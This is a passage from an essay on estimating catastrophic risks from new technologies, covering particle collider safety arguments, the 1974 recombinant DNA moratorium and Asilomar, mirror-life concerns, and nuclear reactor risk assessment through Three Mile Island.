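The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such a mistake does to a risk estimate. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

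P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is unsound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), because its estimate cannot include the chance that the argument is wrong.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, and the reader gives that one in a thousand too. Then:

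P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

Including the chance of a flaw raises the risk from the reported one in a billion to about one in a million, so almost all of the risk comes from that chance. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10%. It can also only push a very small estimate upward, because there is almost no room below it.

Retraction rates offer a rough check on whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate may be higher, though physics may have a lower one than medicine. Kent's own paper on collider risk misstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in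 2015, after Johnson queried the figure.

Ord and colleagues divide such errors into three kinds. A theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. A model can leave out something that the theory covers, as at Castle Bravo. And a calculation can go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another metric. If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds, the chance that an argument is sound is:

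P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The supernova argument needs about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The argument's upper bound on the risk is 2 in a billion per year. This bound is larger than the risk from a possible error only if the chance of catastrophe, given an error, is below about 7 in 10 million.

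### Why survival is weak evidence

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a flaw in part of the case for its safety. Observers can exist only where no catastrophe has wiped them out, so they would find their own planet intact however common such catastrophes were. The Earth's long survival is therefore weak evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

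*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show the size of this effect. For example, if half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe that only one planet in ten survives, 550 planets still have observers, and 50 of those, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who judged the danger from their planets' histories would put it at 9%, when it was 50%. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, they would put it at zero.

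The flaw affects some scenarios more than others. If strangelets or black holes destroyed stars and planets, astronomers on Earth could see the results from a safe distance. But a bubble of vacuum decay travels at the speed of light, so nobody would see it before it arrived.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate the risk of vacuum decay. The planet formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They argued that if space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural collisions would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so the risk from colliders would be below 10^-12 a year.

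Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction was mistaken. If planets are destroyed at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer that rate from the Earth's late formation. This argument is convincing for strangelets and black holes, which threaten only existing planets, but less convincing for vacuum decay, which could also destroy a region of space before planets formed there. Kent also noted that the Brookhaven study's more cautious assumptions supported a factor of only 10 instead of 1,000.

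### Several arguments in case one fails

The fear of black holes returned with the LHC. In 1999 Busza and colleagues had called a collider powerful enough to make them "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes what happened next. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make black holes if space has extra dimensions, because gravity could then be much stronger at short distances. CERN responded in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theorists widely accept but nobody had observed. The next year a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new study.

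*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) is a good example of how to protect a conclusion from errors in the argument for it. Giddings and Mangano first defend the evaporation argument, which they think is almost certainly right, and then suppose that it is wrong.

If black holes do not evaporate, most would still carry electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes for billions of years, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them, yet both the Earth and the Sun still exist. Black holes could therefore be dangerous only if they lose their charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory that allows this.

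Even if such black holes existed, how fast one would grow inside the Earth would depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to consume the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes in white dwarfs, dead stars dense enough to trap them, and these would have consumed the stars long ago. Yet astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at any distance. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another check.

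The paper also errs on the side of caution, assuming that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars. It does not rely on the Earth's survival alone, but also on the survival of white dwarfs, because people on Earth would still be here to notice if one were destroyed.

The more independent the extra arguments are, the more they help. If three arguments each have a one-in-100 chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all of them, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 1,000. For example, four engineering reviews of the LHC's own magnets all missed the same simple imbalance of forces in the design, and one of the magnets blew apart during a test in 2007.

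Giddings and Mangano's arguments share some assumptions about cosmic rays and about how black holes grow. But the theory of evaporation and the ages of white dwarfs have little in common, so one mistake is unlikely to undermine both. According to Johnson, however, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger remained, and Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points.

Their paper contains no probability of disaster. In a talk, however, Mangano gave a figure below 10^-40 for the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That figure holds only if the astrophysics is right, and nobody can be that sure it is.

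### How far the formula settles the matter

Ord and colleagues praised the paper but thought it should not be the final word. If L is the largest number of expected deaths that society would accept from the LHC, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the formula requires that:

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ L ÷ 6.5 billion

With L set at a generous 1,000, the right-hand side is about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

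This seems too pessimistic for the black holes. A flaw in the white-dwarf calculation would not make black holes stable or give space extra dimensions of the right size. Several unlikely things would still have to be true for anyone to be in danger, and most flaws would leave the Earth safe. In 2001 the Brookhaven argument about black holes failed because it turned out to rest on a doubtful assumption, but the Earth was not harmed.

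The method's main weakness is that P(X|not A) is a guess. The table shows how the result changes with that guess for a report that puts the risk at one in a billion, with the chance that the report is flawed held at one in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
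| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

The answer changes by a factor of 100,000. A supporter of the incalculability position could fairly object that the formula only replaces one unknown number with another. But the new number is more useful, because it represents how great physicists would consider the danger if their best argument failed. They can lower that figure with independent arguments, but not by making the original calculation more precise.

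Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel.

Some defenders of the LHC used a version of the pencil argument. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that, under quantum mechanics, there was a minuscule chance the collider would make dragons that might eat people. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics feared a specific process that published theories allowed. His reply answers the pencil and dragon examples, but it gives no standard for how plausible a process must be before people have to take it seriously.

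The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues might have made a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they did and that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that their argument is sound still brings the total risk to about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure. So a reader can seriously doubt their method and still arrive at a much larger risk than the report states.

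### What a year's delay would have cost

Delaying the LHC by a year would have postponed discoveries, including that of the Higgs boson, and left expensive equipment idle. The waste would have been less than CERN's whole annual budget, which was 1.1 billion Swiss francs in 2014. Some research at CERN has had practical benefits, most notably the World Wide Web, but Johnson describes these as rare and unpredictable.

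Suppose, to favor the case against waiting, that a year's delay would have wasted the entire budget, and that society would spend 10 million francs to save one life. The wasted money could then have saved 110 lives, while a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. If another year of study would certainly detect any real danger, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 110 in 6.5 billion, or about 1 in 60 million. If the study would detect only one real danger in ten, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 6 million.

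Whether the remaining risk was that high depends on the guess discussed above. Anyone who accepted the 1.5 in 10 million from the LHC inequality should have wanted another year of study if that year had a better than 11% chance of detecting a real danger. But someone who trusted all of Giddings and Mangano's arguments would have estimated a far lower risk and gained nothing by waiting. Their nine months of work on those arguments was well worth doing, because it filled a gap left by doubts about evaporation.

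More time would also have allowed specific precautions. Ord and colleagues recommended having one team defend the experiment's safety while another tried to find a danger, and Kent suggested a cautious programme of preliminary experiments before a collider's full use. Shortly after the LHC's launch in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnets, which delayed collisions by more than a year, until late 2009.

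### The courts

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in the United States and Europe. In 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a suit over U.S. involvement in the project because the court lacked jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiff had shown only a speculative fear of harm. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint the same year, holding that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough to support it. None of these courts held a trial on whether the collider was safe.

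A trial would have been difficult, because most experts had a stake in the outcome. By CERN's account, half of the world's particle physicists came there for their research. All five members of the group that wrote its 2008 safety report, including Mangano, worked in its theory division. John Ellis, another physicist who worked on a safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". CERN also told its officials to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

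Johnson argues that judges should ask who made a safety assessment, what they stood to lose, and how much room its complexity left for bias. These questions are a sensible way to judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, but they can't show that the experiment is dangerous, since people with a stake in a conclusion are often right. It might have helped more to follow Kent's proposal that society agree on an acceptable risk well before any experiment and involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

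Numbers did not always improve the debate. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the risk from the LHC at no more than 1 in 50 million. According to Ellis, Rees later told him that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

### What the safe years prove

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the LHC has been running, with long breaks, since 2009. The Earth's survival since then is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the risk were one in a million every year, the chance of 25 safe years in a row would be 99.9975%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. We can hardly distinguish between the two from survival alone, and a sudden catastrophe would leave nobody to record it.

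Some catastrophes would also be too slow to have happened yet. In one of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios, with two extra dimensions, a black hole would need tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. Their evidence against that scenario is the age of white dwarfs, and the LHC's years of safe operation add almost nothing to it.

The detectors' results are more informative. Searches at the LHC have found no black holes and no extra dimensions, which makes the conditions for a disaster less likely at the energies it has reached. These results do not settle the question for more powerful colliders. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to recalculate the production, capture and growth of black holes for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

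## The voluntary halt to recombinant DNA experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different species. In 1974 eleven of them asked scientists worldwide to stop some of this work until people understood the danger better. Physicists could check their fears about nitrogen and strangelets against theory and observations of stars, but the biologists had no theory that could predict how a new organism would behave and no record of earlier ones. Seven months later biologists agreed to restart most of the work, although they still had not calculated the risk.

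### The letter of 1974

Biologists call the joined molecules recombinant DNA and usually copy them by putting them into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows easily in the laboratory but also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object and later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work.

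Several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. But this evidence was about the natural virus, and nobody had been exposed to the new combinations of DNA.

At a conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that the loss of five or ten lives might be small compared with the number that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, objected that the dead might include people who had no part in the work or the fame it brought. Those people would be in much the same position as the emigrants on Clifford's ship.

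In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also advised caution with other animal DNA, and asked for an international meeting and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the research. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

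The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The first condition is close to the position that a technology should wait until its risks can be calculated with confidence. The second allows work to resume while the risk is still unknown, as long as the organisms cannot escape, and the halt ended under this condition.

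According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the halt, although many protested.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. On the second day Watson, who had signed the letter, called for lifting it without the detailed restrictions that a working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Little new evidence about the hazards had emerged in that time.

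The meeting did produce a safeguard. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The idea was not entirely new, but it caught on so quickly that one group worked late into the night and had designed a safer carrier virus by morning. On the last day the participants approved a statement that let most work proceed under safeguards. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

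In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed that containment should match the estimated risk, though they acknowledged that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and expected to reclassify them as experience accumulated. They wanted protection to be greatest at the beginning. They still deferred a few kinds of experiment, including work with DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms and large-scale work with products that might cause harm.

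In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme for staged deployment into detailed guidelines that were stricter than the original. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 used a weakened K-12, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal feeding tests to confirm this.

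A rough formula helps to explain why weakened bacteria were so useful:

expected outbreaks = bacteria that escape × chance that each survives × chance that a survivor starts an outbreak

Nobody knew the last number, but whatever it was, the result would be 100 million times smaller with a host that had a one-in-100-million chance of survival than with one that always survived. Biologists could also measure survival with harmless bacteria before putting any worrying DNA into them.

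The formula does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so spilling it would leave about 10,000 survivors even at the EK2 standard. If each survivor had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak, the expected number of outbreaks would be 0.01, but at one in a thousand it would be 10. The guidelines therefore still rested on a guess about that chance. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), its draft environmental assessment, states that nobody could precisely assess either the benefits or the risks, and that confidence in the rules rested essentially on the judgment of scientists.

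The NIH issued the rules before that assessment was done, although under US environmental law the assessment was supposed to come first. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, argued that a dangerous organism was more likely to escape while laboratories had no rules to follow. Delaying a safeguard is also risky, and in this case the principle of calculating risks before acting was a reason for more caution sooner.

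### Testing the fear with a mouse virus

The NIH also planned experiments to measure the danger. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, led a study of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. They wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could infect an animal. The test was stringent because even a little active virus would leave detectable signs of infection in a mouse. It was also fairly safe, since polyoma was not known to harm people.

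Israel, Chan, Rowe, Martin and other colleagues reported the results in two papers in *Science* in March 1979, both titled *Molecular Cloning of Polyoma Virus DNA in Escherichia coli*. In one, they gave mice live bacteria containing the complete viral DNA, by mouth or by injection, and no mouse became infected. In the other, Chan and colleagues used a virus that infects bacteria to carry the polyoma DNA. Material with a single copy of the DNA never caused infection. Material with two joined copies was at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma virus when injected, and caused no detectable infection when swallowed.

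So the natural virus was far more dangerous to mice than the artificial combination. This was strong evidence against one of the main fears of 1974, that bacteria might become a new route for spreading tumour viruses.

A test on a limited number of animals cannot rule out rare events, but large doses help. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, the chance of infection per mouse could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If each mouse received a billion bacteria, the chance per bacterium could be no more than about 3 in 100 billion. A larger limitation was that the study covered only one virus in weakened *E. coli*, so its results could not show what a toxin gene would do.

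The Rowe and Martin study was long delayed. Time's *Doomsday* reported that "worst case" tests with animal tumour viruses would begin one summer in a sealed trailer behind barbed wire at the NIH. Opponents sued to block the study in May 1977, and the government did not win until March 1978, as Fredrickson recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The opponents were trying to stop the experiment most likely to show whether they were right, but their position was coherent. Someone who thinks a danger is too great to risk can reasonably object to a test that might release it.

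By the time the papers came out, the NIH had already relaxed its rules. The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, exempting many experiments and reducing containment requirements for others. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, one reason was that no experiment with *E. coli* had produced harmful effects. Another was a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, which concluded that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The NIH later relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

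### Learning from use

The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who voted against the Asilomar statement, later asked how anyone could find out whether the danger was real without experimenting and taking "a minimum of risk". If only experiments can reveal a danger, halting them also prevents people from learning whether the halt is necessary. Fredrickson similarly complained in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled" the effort to find the actual risks.

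David Collingridge described a more general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, industries and habits have grown up around it, and control has become slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can notice early and correct cheaply.

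Recombinant DNA fits the first half of the dilemma well. In 1974 a letter was enough to stop the work, because the field was small and depended on public money. The NIH could later enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, much as the US government paused funding in 2014 for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But rules can become hard to change too. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, yet they barely changed for thirty months. The NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and each proposed change had to go through hearings, lawyers and environmental reviews. Staged deployment works only if people can move to the next stage once the evidence supports it.

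The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticised a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything without first proving it harmless. Since people discover many harms only by trying things, the rule prevents them from getting the proof it requires. It also blocks unforeseen benefits, including new ways of preventing other harms. Wildavsky preferred many small trials by different people, because each mistake would be limited and the others could learn from it. He thought societies gained more safety from the wealth and knowledge to recover from surprises than from trying to predict them all.

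This is a good argument about most technologies, but it assumes that someone survives the mistake and can correct it. In *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an essay on nuclear power, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people can learn by trial and error only if the errors are small and are noticed in time to correct them. A self-copying organism could violate both conditions, since one release might spread everywhere, and a cancer virus might take decades to cause visible harm.

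Containment was an attempt to meet Goodin's conditions. Using *E. coli* that cannot live outside the laboratory makes errors smaller, and regular blood tests for staff, which the Asilomar statement recommended, make them easier to notice. The polyoma study also made errors smaller, by choosing a danger to mice instead of people. Wildavsky could fairly count all this as trial and error, but scientists could run these trials safely only because they had first spent time finding ways to limit the damage.

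Knowledge of the risks also came from sources other than experience with the technology. Specialists in infection already knew much of the information about K-12 that reassured people at Falmouth, and Fredrickson regretted that the scientists who drafted the rules had not consulted more of them. As with lithium-7 before Castle Bravo, part of the missing information already existed, but the people who needed it had not asked for it.

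### What the halt cost

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the rules that followed set the research back by two or three years at most. The halt lasted only seven months, so most of that delay came from the rules.

The effect on patients is harder to estimate. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in 1982, but people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle. Growth hormone is a more troubling example because until 1985 doctors obtained it from human corpses, and some of it carried a fatal brain disease. If the rules delayed the safer recombinant version by even a few months, some patients may have died as a result.

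Some critics wanted a longer delay. *Gene Implantation*, by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists, argued that the benefits would be worth just as much whether they arrived in 20 years or 25. This is a mistake, because if a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year arrives five years late, 5,000 people die whom it would have saved. The group could still have argued that the danger justified such a loss.

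Watson and Lederberg opposed the restrictions for the opposite reason. Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law. None of the twelve bills introduced in Congress passed, but he was right that the rules would be hard to loosen. By 1980 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to make the guidelines voluntary.

It would be unfair to call the halt needless because the feared organisms never appeared, since the people who had to decide in 1974 had little evidence either way. Fredrickson proposed that anyone judging Asilomar should disregard both the absence of disasters and the discoveries that were made. By that standard the halt looks sensible, since it was short, covered only the most worrying experiments and had stated conditions for ending. The wait also expanded scientists' options, because it led to weakened bacteria that let them do experiments that would otherwise have been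 too dangerous.

The halt's effect on public trust is less clear. Walters thought the scientists' openness increased confidence in them. Fredrickson defended the original caution but believed it led to a "dangerous overreaction", with lawsuits and angry hearings in university towns.

Others objected to what Asilomar left out. In an open letter from Science for the People, the bacterial geneticist Jonathan Beckwith and other signers demanded public participation and doubted that molecular biologists could regulate their own work wisely. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had kept the agenda to laboratory safety, with little attention to weapons or the ethics of altering human genes, which made agreement possible in three and a half days. The narrow guest list was harder to defend, because more experts on infection might have led to looser rules sooner, which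 the scientists themselves wanted.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Thirty-eight scientists made another appeal to their colleagues in December 2024, in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life consistently uses one form for its proteins and the other for its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

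The 38 feared that such a bacterium could infect people, animals and plants while largely escaping their immune defences, which recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. One reason for doubt is that much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, but the 38 replied that it could live on nutrients that have no handedness.

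In 1974 Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause until they could assess the hazard or contain it. The 2024 article asked that nobody create mirror bacteria at all, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The case for this calculation-first position is stronger for mirror bacteria than it was for recombinant DNA. Ordinary bacteria exchange genes in nature, but no mirror organism is known, so there is no natural record to consult. Weakened bacteria are also less reassuring if a single failure could be permanent, or if somebody could later deliberately repair the weakness.

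Waiting also gives up less, because the hoped-for benefits, such as longer-lasting medicines, come mostly from mirror-image molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Researchers can use the same molecules to study how immune systems respond, so they can learn about the danger without making the cell itself. A ban would also give up benefits nobody has thought of yet, as Wildavsky would reply, but those are a weak reason to risk an error that might be impossible to reverse.

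The appeal has won wide support. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* in 2025 that almost everyone agreed creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving harder than it might seem, partly because scientists have to decide where useful research on mirror molecules should stop. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported in June that some scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

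Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, say that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. Control is still easy in Collingridge's sense, because no laboratory has a mirror organism to give up and no industry depends on one. A limit set too early might block harmless chemistry, but scientists can relax it later if they learn that the danger is smaller than they feared, whereas they may be unable to recall a mirror bacterium that has escaped.

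## Nuclear power: calculated accident rates against the record

In 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finished calculating how often an American nuclear power station would have its worst kind of accident, in which the reactor's core overheats and melts. No reactor of the kind they studied had yet had such an accident. Since then, several cores have melted, and reactors have run long enough to compare the calculated rate with the actual one.

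### Event trees and fault trees

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to estimate the risk of accidents in the 1960s. One rough estimate implied two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another implied less than one accident in 100 million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The AEC's staff found the figures useless, and the agency did not publish them. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) is a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975. It relates that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but engineers lacked the data and methods to show it. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed better methods, and Rasmussen's team borrowed them.

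The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, which means it calculated both how likely accidents were and how much harm they would do.

A core can melt even after the nuclear reaction has stopped, because the fuel remains radioactive and keeps producing heat. Water must therefore keep flowing over it. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. For illustration, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. This path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding the rates of all the paths that end in a melted core gives the total rate.

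Engineers can calculate a figure such as one in 100 with a fault tree, which starts with the failure of a system and works backward to the possible causes. Emergency cooling might fail because the water tank is empty, because someone left a valve shut, or because the main pump and its backup both break down. Engineers have plenty of records of broken pumps and maintenance mistakes, many from other industries, so they can estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened from the rates of smaller, more frequent failures.

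The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a flood, the calculation becomes:

chance that both fail = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

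That is about once in 1,000 demands, or ten times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A third pump would barely help if the shared cause disabled it too. Similarly, extra safety arguments for a collider add little if one mistake undermines them all.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. The team judged its probabilities accurate to within a factor of five, so the rate could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

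The Reactor Safety Study estimated that most meltdowns would be mild, causing less than one death and under a million dollars of damage outside the plant. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people soon afterward would happen once in a million years across 100 reactors, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many in an American town. The study left it to society to decide whether such risks were acceptable, and acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every possible accident.

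### The review of 1978

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, some critics and some defenders, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the melt rate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. Its factor of five was too small, though they could not say what the right factor was. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the estimate might be right but there was no way to know.

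Lewis and colleagues' best example is a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. If the rods fail independently, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 makes the other two rods fail as well, the chance is one in a million. The study used one in a billion, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the two chances is about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They saw no reason to take the one-in-a-trillion figure seriously, since it ignored linked failures, which the calculation was supposed to address.

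A fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown that a single event could damage several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The fire damaged the systems' cables, and after five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven valves that relieved the reactor's pressure. Their only source of extra water was a small pump meant for another purpose. They improvised, repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The reviewers noted that Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents, but had also underestimated the ability of trained people to recover from a bad situation.

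Rasmussen's team later put the chance that the fire could have melted the core at one in 300. The team assumed that the last four valves had failed at random times, although they had failed because their shared air supply ran out. The reviewers remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

Rasmussen's estimates were also in doubt because his team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, some of which lacked an automatic safety feature that greatly reduced the calculated risk from one type of accident. Reasonable estimates of later cancer deaths could be five or even ten times higher than the team's. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could prove,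 a view close to the position that such risks cannot be calculated. Some members of the review group thought that accidents nobody had identified would raise the total risk by a small factor at most, while others had a nagging worry that something important would turn up.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the NRC as saying that it no longer regarded the study's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents" as reliable.

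### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators had stopped. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The strong, nearly airtight containment building around the reactor held, and very little radiation reached the public.

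American reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years by then. Even if the total was 500, the study's rate implied just a one-in-40 chance of a core melt in that time. The accident therefore suggested that the rate was too low, though a single accident is weak evidence.

The study was much better at identifying what was likely to go wrong. It had found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down contributed heavily to the risk, and all of these played a part at Three Mile Island. Before the study, regulators had worried mostly about a very large pipe suddenly breaking. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's findings. The NRC had rightly stopped trusting the overall number, but it had also made too little use of these more reliable findings.

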